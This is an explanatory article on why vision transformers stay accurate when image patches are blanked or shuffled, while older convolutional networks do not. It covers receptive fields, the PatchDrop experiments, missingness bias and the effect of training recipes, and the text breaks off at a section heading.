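# Vision transformers and convolutional networks on images with missing or shuffled patches

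## How the two kinds of network read an image

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 more for validation. They mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct; random guessing gives 0.1%. Two families of neural network dominate the task. A convolutional network, or CNN, slides small filters over the picture, so its early layers respond only to small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

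Vision transformers and convolutional networks (CNNs) behave very differently on images with missing or shuffled patches. In 2021, researchers reported that vision transformers often still identify the object when half or more of the patches are blank, while the accuracy of older CNNs falls to chance. They also reported that transformers handle shuffled patches well. The reasons are disputed. Part of the gap comes from how the networks were trained, and part from what replaces the missing patches. Some researchers also consider insensitivity to shuffling a defect, because it means the network relies on small-scale patterns that fail on unfamiliar kinds of image.

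### Convolution and the receptive field

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers, typically 3 by 3. The layer places a filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each number by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output grid. Then it moves the filter by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeats. The filter's numbers stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to one anywhere in the image. The next layer takes the output grid as its input.

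Each output value therefore depends on a limited window of the original picture, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of that window for a chain of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

When all strides are 1, each 3 by 3 layer widens the window by two pixels. A stride of 2 doubles what each later layer adds. The first layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN from 2015 that serves as the standard baseline, has a stride of 2 and 7 by 7 filters, which give a window 7 pixels across. A pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, widens the window to 11 pixels. Each 3 by 3 filter in the first stage then adds 8, and the stage ends with a window of 35 pixels. By the last layer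 the window is 483 pixels across, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input.

In theory, the receptive field at the top of ResNet-50 covers the whole image, but the pixels in it do not count equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence as the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. A pixel in the centre reaches the output along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the margin does so along very few. For a stack of $n$ layers with equal weights and filters of width $k$, they showed that influence falls off like a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. Twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis falls within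 a strip some 15 pixels wide. The full receptive field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective part grows only with the square root of depth. The proof covers simplified networks. In real ones, subsampling and training widen the effective field, while skip connections (shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which ResNets use throughout) narrow it.

### Local evidence goes a long way on ImageNet

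In 2019, two results from the University of Tübingen suggested that a network can do well on ImageNet while using little information about how an object's parts fit together.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each value in its top layer depends on at most a small square of the image. They replaced many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which by the formula above add nothing to the receptive field. The resulting network, BagNet, scores each square separately for every class and averages the scores over the image. The averaging discards location, and the content of one square cannot change the score of another. In the paper's example, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole one.

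BagNet's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest scores, was 80.5% with squares 17 pixels wide and 87.6% with squares 33 pixels wide. The first figure is level with AlexNet, the CNN that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93%. Some of the evidence BagNet used had little to do with the object. Anglers tend to hold a tench up for the camera, and BagNet often recognised the fish by fingers against a greenish background.

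Small squares of an image can be enough to classify it, but this doesn't prove that ordinary CNNs rely on them, so Brendel and Bethge tested this too. They masked separate parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect. In VGG-16, an older CNN, they nearly did when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so the evidence that they rely on small squares is weaker for ResNet-50 and its successors.

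The second result concerned whether networks classify images by texture or by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, was a 2018 preprint that reached a conference in 2019. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface look of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People and four CNNs sorted these images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training images. Work in 2025 revised the texture-bias claim, but in 2021 people judged the new transformers with it in mind.

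### A 224-pixel image inside a vision transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images, with patches of an image in place of words.

Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Cutting it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network writes these out as a row and multiplies the row by a learned matrix $E$. The product is a token, the vector that represents the patch from then on; in the Base-sized model it has $D = 768$ entries. In front of the 196 patch tokens the network places one more, the class token, whose starting value is learned and is the same for every image. To each of the 197 tokens it then adds a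 position embedding, a learned vector that belongs to that slot in the sequence:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The position embeddings are a vision transformer's only record of where each patch was in the image. Before training, they contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column.

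Self-attention then mixes the tokens. From each token the network computes three shorter vectors with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a raw score for how much token $j$ should contribute to the new version of token $i$. The network divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, and passes each token's row of scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The new token is the weighted sum of all the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

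$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For 197 tokens, the attention weights form a 197 by 197 table. The Base model runs twelve of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel with $d = 64$ and combines their results. A small two-layer network then transforms each token separately, and skip connections run around both steps. The model stacks twelve of these blocks. A classifier computes the class scores from the final state of the class token alone, so the patches can affect the scores only through what attention has carried into that token.

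A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every part of an image, whereas a transformer's attention weights depend on the content of the tokens. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) make this difference central to their explanation of robustness in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. A transformer can in principle give almost no weight to a token that holds nothing useful. Their PatchDrop test sets the pixels of chosen patches to zero, and the network classifies the image from the remaining patches.

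Attention can span the whole image from the first layer, but a trained network may not use that full range. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information, and found that in the lowest layers some heads already covered most of the image while others attended mainly to nearby patches. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in models trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of some 300 million images, but models trained on ImageNet alone did not learn the local heads. They also found that a ResNet's effective receptive fields stayed local and grew gradually with depth, while a ViT's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network. Each ViT token still depended heavily on its own patch, because the skip connections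 carry that patch's information forward.

### Why patch order matters only through the position embeddings

The attention formula does not use a token's position in the sequence. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) note in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that a transformer block therefore ignores patch order. It follows algebraically that, without positional embeddings, shuffling the patches does not change the class token's output.

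Let $X$ be the table of 197 tokens without position embeddings, one per row, with the class token on top. Shuffling the patches turns $X$ into $\Pi X$, where $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that reorders the rows and here leaves the top row in place. The network computes queries, keys and values row by row, so these become $\Pi Q$, $\Pi K$ and $\Pi V$. The scores become

$$\Pi Q(\Pi K)^{\top} = \Pi\,(QK^{\top})\,\Pi^{\top},$$

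which is the old table with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. Softmax works along each row, so it produces the old weights in their new places. Multiplying by $\Pi V$, and using $\Pi^{\top}\Pi = I$, gives

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi QK^{\top}\Pi^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\Pi V = \Pi\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Attention on the shuffled tokens yields the same new tokens in shuffled order. The other parts of a block treat each token separately, so the same is true of the whole block and of any stack of blocks. For a stack $F$, this means $F(\Pi X) = \Pi F(X)$. Since $\Pi$ leaves the top row, which holds the class token, in place, the class token's output is unchanged, and the classifier gives the same answer for every order of the patches.

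Now put the position embeddings $P$ back. The slots stay fixed while the patches move, so the shuffled image enters the network as $\Pi X + P$, which equals $\Pi(X + \Pi^{\top}P)$. Therefore

$$F(\Pi X + P) = \Pi\,F(X + \Pi^{\top}P).$$

Shuffling an image's patches has the same effect on the class token as leaving the patches in place and shuffling their position embeddings, as *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes in a footnote. Any accuracy that a ViT of this design loses on shuffled patches is therefore due to the tokens carrying the wrong position embeddings.

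The argument holds only if each shuffled piece consists of whole patches. Cutting a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid gives pieces 32 pixels wide, or two 16-pixel patches. A 4 by 4 grid gives pieces 56 pixels wide, or three and a half patches, so some tokens straddle a seam and mix pixels from two unrelated pieces. Qin and colleagues made their pieces a multiple of the patch size for this reason. In a CNN, by contrast, overlapping filters cross every seam at any grid size and respond to edges that were not in the original image.

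Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16-pixel patches) without position embeddings, so that it treated each image as a "bag of patches". They then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen output, using five labelled images per ImageNet class. It scored 61.4%, against 64.2% for the standard version. They called this gap large, and it was much larger than the differences among several kinds of position embedding, which were well under half a point. Still, the model without position embeddings kept most of the standard version's accuracy. Unlike BagNet, it lets patches interact. Because it never had position embeddings, its score does not predict how a model trained with them would perform when given wrong ones.

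### The models, their training and the harder test sets

ViT names give the model's size and patch width, so ViT-L/16 is the Large model with 16-pixel patches. The Base model has 86 million parameters and the Large model has 307 million. ViTs need a great deal of training data. With fine-tuning at a higher resolution, ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone and 84.2% after pre-training on JFT-300M.

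DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues at Facebook AI, uses the same architecture with a training recipe that needs only ImageNet. DeiT-B reaches 81.8% accuracy. The smaller DeiT-S reaches 79.8% with 22 million parameters, close to ResNet-50's 23 million, so the two are well suited to comparison in experiments.

*Swin Transformer* (2021) introduced Swin, which brings some locality back into the transformer. Swin starts from 4-pixel patches, computes attention only inside small windows, and uses coarser grids in deeper layers. It shifts the windows between layers so information can cross their borders. The shuffling argument above does not hold for Swin, because moving a patch changes which other patches share its window.

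ConvNeXt is a CNN redesigned along the same lines. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time. They replaced its overlapping first layer with one that reads separate 4-pixel patches, enlarged the later filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, and removed some of the activation and normalisation steps. The resulting network was more accurate on ImageNet than the comparable Swin-T, without using attention. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) describes ConvNeXt as still purely convolutional, with relatively small effective receptive fields in its early layers. Because ConvNeXt and Swin are closely matched in size, computation and accuracy, comparing them is a fairer test of convolution against attention than comparing DeiT with an old ResNet.

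Liu and colleagues first kept the ordinary ResNet-50 architecture and changed only its training. They used a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, with 300 passes through the data instead of the original 90, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Two parts of that recipe are directly relevant to missing patches. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels by area, so a cat picture with 30% of its area replaced by part of a dog picture is labelled 70% cat, 30% dog. Random erasing overwrites a randomly placed rectangle with noise or a constant value. A network trained with both has already been trained on images with foreign or missing regions, while a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe has not. Any comparison between DeiT and that older ResNet therefore mixes the effect of the architecture with the effect of this training.

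Three further test sets use ImageNet's classes but different kinds of image. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that easily mislead classifiers. ImageNet-C applies 19 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity each. ImageNet-R contains cartoons and other artistic renditions. A ViT-B/16 that Qin and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone scored 77.6% on the ordinary validation images, 50.8% on ImageNet-C, 20.3% on ImageNet-R and 6.7% on ImageNet-A.

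## Blanking out patches: the PatchDrop experiments of 2021

PatchDrop measures how much of an image can be removed before a trained classifier stops recognising the object. Naseer and colleagues ran the test on three families of transformer: the original ViT, DeiT, and T2T, which merges neighbouring pixels into tokens over several steps. They used ResNet-50 as a baseline, which performed well among the older CNNs they tried.

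### How the test hides part of an image

PatchDrop uses the same grid of 196 patches as a ViT and turns the chosen ones black. The image keeps its size, so a ViT still receives 196 patch tokens, including those for the black patches. Information loss is the fraction of patches dropped, so 100 black patches give a loss of 51%.

Naseer and colleagues chose which patches to drop in three ways. Random dropping picks patches by chance, and the researchers averaged the accuracy over five runs. Salient dropping targets patches that show the main object, and non-salient dropping targets the background. To tell object from background, they used DINO, a ViT trained on unlabelled images. The class token's attention weights in DINO's last block fall mostly on patches that show the main object, so they can serve as a map of the foreground.

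A salient mask blanks the patches that together hold the top Q% of the foreground information on this map, and a non-salient mask blanks those that hold the lowest Q%. Q is a share of attention rather than area. Half of the foreground information may sit in a tenth of the pixels, so a salient mask at 50% can leave most of the picture visible. The mask for a given image and Q never changes, so one run was enough. DINO is itself a transformer, and the regions it attends to may not match what a person would outline as the object.

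### How much accuracy survives

The scores come from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With half of the patches dropped at random, ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, no better than guessing. DeiT-S, which has about as many parameters, scored 70%, about ten points below its accuracy on intact images. With 80% of the patches dropped, leaving about 39, DeiT models reached about 60%. With 90% dropped, leaving about 20, DeiT-B scored 37%.

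The models ranked in the same order under salient and non-salient patch dropping. DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7% on intact images and 75.5% with half of the patches dropped at random. It was between 68% and 72% when the masks removed half of the patches DINO scored as foreground, or half of those it scored as background.

Naseer and colleagues also measured how far the masks changed each network's internal description of an image. For ResNet-50 they took the feature vector from just before the class scores, and for transformers the class token from the last block. They then correlated the vector $u$ for the intact image with the vector $v$ for the masked one:

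$$\text{corr}(u,v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\hat{u}_i\hat{v}_i, \qquad \hat{u}_i = \frac{u_i - E[u]}{\sigma(u)}$$

Here $E[u]$ is the mean and $\sigma(u)$ the standard deviation. A value of 1 means the two vectors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. TnT-S, in the table below, is a transformer that also runs attention inside each patch.

| Network | 25% dropped | 50% dropped | 75% dropped |
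|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| TnT-S | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

With a quarter of the patches removed, ResNet-50's features already had little in common with its features for the intact images. The same gap appeared in each of 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes, including groups of fairly small objects such as insects and birds.

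These correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because features can stay stable without staying useful. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gives an example from video recognition. Of five video networks, VideoPrism had the most stable features under occlusion, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but it kept the smallest share of its accuracy, 65%. V-JEPA 2.1 kept 91% with a similarity of 0.93.

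### Does the grid favour transformers?

The squares that PatchDrop blacks out line up with a ViT's own patches, so each patch is either untouched or entirely black, and all black patches yield the same vector apart from their position embeddings. A CNN's overlapping filters cross the borders of the black squares and so mix black pixels with intact ones. The test might therefore favor transformers.

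To check this, Naseer and colleagues repeated random dropping with grids from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16. Transformers did best when the side of each square was a multiple of the patch size, as in the 7 by 7 grid, with squares 32 pixels wide. They also beat ResNet-50 on grids that do not line up with the patches, such as 8 by 8. On the 4 by 4 grid, with squares 56 pixels wide, the gap narrowed considerably. The researchers' explanation is that very large holes remove every useful cue, so both kinds of network fail. Alternatively, large holes may harm CNNs less, because a 16-pixel square has 3.5 times as much border per black pixel as a 56-pixel one, so with larger squares a CNN's filters meet fewer artificial edges.

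The next test shifted the masks slightly so that no black square lined up with a ViT patch. Most models behaved as before, but ViT-L, which had done well on aligned masks, did much worse. Its accuracy also dipped on the 16 by 16 grid, whose 14-pixel squares cut across its patches. Another test, PixelDrop, blanked single pixels at random. The transformers remained more accurate than ResNet-50, but with half the pixels blanked, the models generally scored lower than with half the image blanked in whole squares.

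A later study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), found that alignment matters more than these checks suggest. It randomly dropped squares 16 or 8 pixels wide from 5,000 validation images. Every model scored between 92% and 98% on the intact images, well above its usual ImageNet accuracy, so the sample seems to consist of easy images and only comparisons within it are meaningful. VMamba, in the table, is a state-space model, which reads the patches in sequence along four directions and has no self-attention.

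| Network | 50% dropped, 16-pixel squares | 50% dropped, 8-pixel squares | 90% dropped, 16-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8% | 58.1% | 33.7% |
| ViT-B | 89.2% | 40.0% | 19.7% |
| VMamba-B | 90.9% | 58.3% | 41.6% |
| Swin-B | 93.3% | 88.4% | 53.5% |

With half the image removed, ViT-B's accuracy more than halved when the blanked squares shrank from 16 pixels to 8. Each of its 16-pixel patches contains four 8-pixel squares, so only about one patch in sixteen stays intact, and most tokens mix picture with black. Squares of both sizes line up with Swin's 4-pixel patches, and Swin-B lost only five points. But alignment can't fully explain the difference, because ConvNeXt-B also has 4-pixel patches and lost about 30 points.

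### Other networks and a picture in the corner

Naseer and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on particular networks. Swin, which averages all its final tokens instead of using a class token, was also far more robust than ResNet-50. RegNetY, a stronger CNN family, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but still resembled the other CNNs. DeiT-T, with only 5 million parameters, clearly beat all three RegNetY models.

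In another test, the researchers shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224-pixel canvas. The picture fills about a third of the canvas and loses only fine detail. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% over the four corners, with almost no difference between corners, and DeiT-B averaged about 69%. ResNet-50 averaged 5.4%. The whole object is still visible, so lost content cannot explain most of ResNet-50's failure. However, the picture lines up with the ViT grid in every corner, because both its width and the 96-pixel margin are multiples of 16. The test also doesn't include the small picture without the black border, so it doesn't separate the effect of the border from that of the lower resolution.

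A "lesion" test shows roughly where ResNet-50 goes wrong. Naseer and colleagues set a random share of the features inside the network to zero. Accuracy fell to 0.14% when they zeroed a quarter of the features entering the first residual stage, but was still 73.6% when they zeroed three quarters just before the final averaging step. By that late stage, each position has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so the remaining positions can make up for the missing ones. The damage therefore happens early, while the layers are still combining zeros with neighbouring values. DeiT-B scored 57.4% with a quarter of the features entering its first block set to zero, but the researchers warn that the two architectures differ too much to compare these scores directly.

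### The explanation: a receptive field that adapts to the content

Naseer and colleagues attribute the robustness to what they call a flexible and dynamic receptive field. Because attention weights depend on the image, a transformer can give less weight to black patches and gather information from visible ones.

The softmax step in attention makes this plausible. Suppose that half of the patches are black and that each black patch gets a raw score 5 lower than each visible one. The black patches then receive a combined share of

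$$\frac{e^{-5}}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.7\%$$

of the attention weight. The weights still sum to 1, so the visible patches take up the rest and the new token is almost entirely an average of visible content. An ordinary convolution has no such correction, so black pixels enter the sum with their usual weight.

The researchers offer attention maps as evidence. They put the same random mask on every validation image, ran the images through DeiT-B and averaged each head's attention. Heads in the early layers attended to the whole image, including the black squares, while heads in later layers concentrated on the visible parts. In the corner test, DeiT-T's later layers likewise attended to whichever corner held the picture.

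They also argued against two alternative explanations for the transformers' robustness to missing patches. Their transformers relied on texture less than comparable CNNs did, which counts against the idea that they were using scraps of texture in the remaining patches. Accuracy also held up fairly well when the patches were moderately shuffled, which counts against the idea that position embeddings helped the transformers reconstruct the layout from a few patches.

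The maps show that attention moves to the visible patches, but not that this movement preserves the accuracy. Naseer and colleagues did not test this directly by holding the attention weights at their values for the intact image and checking whether accuracy collapsed.

Results from other architectures weaken the explanation further. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, reran random PatchDrop on five matched pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin networks. The older CNNs in the original test had lost half of their accuracy with about 10% of patches missing and nearly all of it with about 40% missing, but ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy even beyond 50%. Swin was only slightly better than ConvNeXt below 50%, though much better above it. In the scores that Malik and colleagues report, ConvNeXt-B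 and ViT-B are level with 50% of patches missing, and ConvNeXt-B is 14 points ahead at 90%. A network whose filters do not adapt to the image can therefore withstand the loss of half the patches. Adaptive attention may still help at extreme losses, where Swin has a clear lead, but ViT-B attends to the whole image at once and has no such lead.

### The training recipes differed

Ruiz and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of transformers with CNNs because the CNNs used somewhat outdated designs and training recipes. The parts of DeiT's recipe most relevant to PatchDrop are CutMix, which Touvron and colleagues set to 1.0, and random erasing, which they applied with probability 0.25. The original recipe for ViT-B used neither. Random erasing is especially similar to PatchDrop. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes two variants, one of which sets the erased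 region to zero, as PatchDrop does to its patches.

DeiT is hard to test without these steps. Touvron and colleagues removed one training ingredient at a time and kept all other settings the same. Without random erasing, DeiT-B failed to train properly and reached 4.3% accuracy. They suspect that the other settings did not suit training without random erasing.

ViT-L's trouble with shifted masks fits the view that training matters. Naseer and colleagues point out that ViT-L, unlike DeiT, was trained without heavy augmentation. CutMix and random erasing place their rectangles anywhere in an image, so DeiT's training data often included tokens that were part picture and part something else, while ViT-L's did not. The researchers also suggest ViT-L's size as a possible cause, since it has more than three times as many parameters as DeiT-B.

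Models with the same architecture can also differ in robustness depending on how they were trained. *PatchDropout* (2022) describes a way to train ViTs on a random subset of each image's patches, mainly to save computation. In every case tested, these ViTs were more robust to missing image content than ViTs trained on all patches.

The amount of training data matters for other kinds of robustness too. In an early study, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google Research compared ViTs with ResNets on corrupted and unusual images, but not on images with missing patches. ViTs trained only on ImageNet were less robust than ResNets of similar size, while those pre-trained on much larger sets were generally at least as robust. When the researchers let patches attend only to nearby patches at test time, accuracy on intact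 images declined only gradually.

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from a side experiment by Naseer and colleagues, who trained DeiT models on the repainted, or stylised, ImageNet of Geirhos and colleagues. They switched off all augmentation for these models because it made training unstable, so the networks were never trained on CutMix collages or images with erased rectangles. The DeiTs still withstood PatchDrop better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same stylised images. They were weak classifiers (DeiT-S reached 52.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet), and stylised images may have effects of their own. Even so, CutMix and random erasing cannot account for the whole gap between DeiT and ResNet-50.

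### PatchDrop as a standard test

Researchers now routinely measure robustness by dropping random patches, often to compare training methods within one architecture. Lee and colleagues did this with ConvNeXt and Swin on three grid sizes to assess a new augmentation. In video recognition, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* reports a patch-dropping test on clips from the EGTEA dataset. At a dropout setting of 0.5, V-JEPA 2.1 kept 61.1% accuracy and VideoMAEv2 kept 8.8%. Both models learned by filling in masked patches. They differ mainly in that VideoMAEv2 predicts raw pixels, while V-JEPA 2.1 predicts an abstract representation of the hidden content.

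*CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the test on self-supervised image models. It starts from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. In this kind of training, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. One loss compares the two networks' class tokens, and another compares their tokens for patches masked in the student's input. Dai and colleagues found that the class token came to rely on a few informative patches, such as an animal's eyes or mouth.

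Their analysis traces this habit to the softmax weights. If $\pi_i$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $i$, the class-token loss sends that patch's value vector a training signal of size $\pi_i\lVert g\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient at the point where the class token reads out the patches. Patches that already receive little attention therefore learn little about the image as a whole through this route. CODI's remedy is to blend a little of the teacher's class-token output into the target for every masked patch:

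$$\tilde{p}_i = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{patch}} + \alpha\,p^{\text{cls}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Dai and colleagues then hid random patches and classified each image by a vote among the most similar training images, a method known as k-nearest neighbours. On intact images, the Small model scored 77.1% with CODI and 76.9% with their own DINOv2. CODI was ahead at every masking level from 0% to 90%, and its lead grew as they hid more patches. In a harsher test, they hid the patches to which the class token attended most, and CODI again kept a clear advantage. They report single runs without error bars, so the small differences at low masking levels are less certain than the large ones at high levels.

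Both models have the same architecture, and both were trained with masks over 10% to 50% of the patches in half of their large image crops. The difference between them therefore comes from the training target. Adaptive attention lets a transformer ignore missing patches, but it can also make the network depend on a handful of patches. How well the network performs without those patches depends partly on how widely it has learned to draw evidence from across the image.

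## Blank pixels versus removed tokens

PatchDrop replaces missing content with black squares, which add dark areas and sharp edges that were not in the photograph and that a network can respond to. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the substitute pixels rather than by the loss of the original content. The larger this bias is, the less of ResNet-50's collapse in PatchDrop reflects lost information.

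### What each network receives in place of a missing patch

A CNN slides its filters over every position of a full grid, so each missing pixel needs a value, and filling it with zero can create a false signal. Take a 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges whose three columns hold 1, 0 and −1. Over a plain wall of brightness 0.5, the left and right columns cancel and the output is 0. Where the wall meets a blacked-out square on its right, the left column still sums to 1.5 and the right column adds nothing, so the output is 1.5, which indicates an edge that is not in the scene. Layers also add learned constants to their sums, so even the middle of a black square can produce a signal.

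*Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two further problems. Zeroing many pixels changes the distribution of pixel values, so the image no longer resembles the training data. The hole also shrinks from layer to layer, because a filter centred just inside it still covers some visible pixels and its output is not zero. After enough layers, the hole disappears.

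A ViT does not need substitute pixels for missing patches. Jain and colleagues added the position embeddings first and then deleted the tokens of the missing patches, so the remaining tokens still contain information about where their patches were. Attention works with any number of tokens. With 98 of 196 patches removed, the attention table shrinks from 197 by 197 to 99 by 99.

Dropping a token ensures that it receives no attention, whatever the network has learned, whereas a black patch remains a token and always receives at least a little. However, a ViT can only drop whole tokens. When a missing region covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, so the ViT loses slightly more of the image than the CNN does.

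### ResNet-50 sees mazes and crosswords

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, blacking out the missing patches for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. They trained both networks with only random cropping and flipping, without CutMix or similar augmentation. This avoids the difference in training recipes that complicates comparisons of DeiT with the older ResNet-50. They removed 16-pixel patches in random order, most salient first or least salient first, using a ResNet-50's saliency map to rank the patches for both networks.

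In one example, parts of a photograph of a flatworm were masked. ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S either kept the label flatworm or changed it to sea slug. Across the whole sample, as random patches went black, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the grid of squares more than the original photographs.

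Jain and colleagues measured the drift by class entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy of a network's predicted classes is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ if the predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, and 0 if every image is put in the same class. ResNet-50's entropy fell steeply as more patches went black, while that of ViT-S stayed high. This helps explain an accuracy of 0.1%, which can come from giving nearly the same few answers to every image as well as from guessing at random. The validation set has 50 images of each class, so a network that labelled all 50,000 images "maze" would score exactly 0.1%.

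Two other measures track individual images. The first is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause. ViT-S kept its original prediction for many images even when large parts were missing. For images whose prediction did change, the second measure compares the old and new classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Two dog breeds are close together in WordNet, while a dog and a crossword are far apart. Once a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones, while ViT-S's remained related.

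Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel instead of black produced a similar bias. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still holds information about what was there. ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks all showed the bias too. It was weaker with very large patches, since large holes look less like a puzzle. That fits the narrower gap between transformers and ResNet-50 that Naseer and colleagues saw with squares 56 pixels wide.

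### Black pixels in a ViT

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding patches. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues added a third condition, ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. It did much better than ResNet-50 on class entropy, unchanged predictions and WordNet similarity, though not as well as ViT-S with dropped tokens.

With the same black squares and the same basic augmentation, the ViT was still clearly more robust than the convolutional network. The gap between the two ViT conditions shows how much black pixels harm a ViT, and it was smaller than the gap between the two architectures. The DeiT models that Naseer and colleagues trained without augmentation also withstood PatchDrop better than ResNet-50. However, neither comparison with a convolutional network shows that self-attention is necessary for this robustness.

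Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested RepLKNet, a CNN with filters as large as 31 by 31. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the 16-pixel patches at random. The accuracy of ResNet-50 and of BiT, a larger network of the ResNet type, collapsed by the time half the patches were missing. RepLKNet held up about as well as ViT and did better than ViT at extreme levels of masking. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is larger than the usual dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. A 31 by 31 filter covers 961 positions at once, so it can span a black square and still take in plenty of the visible image around it, which the small filters in the early layers of ResNet-50 cannot do.

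### Retraining with half the patches missing

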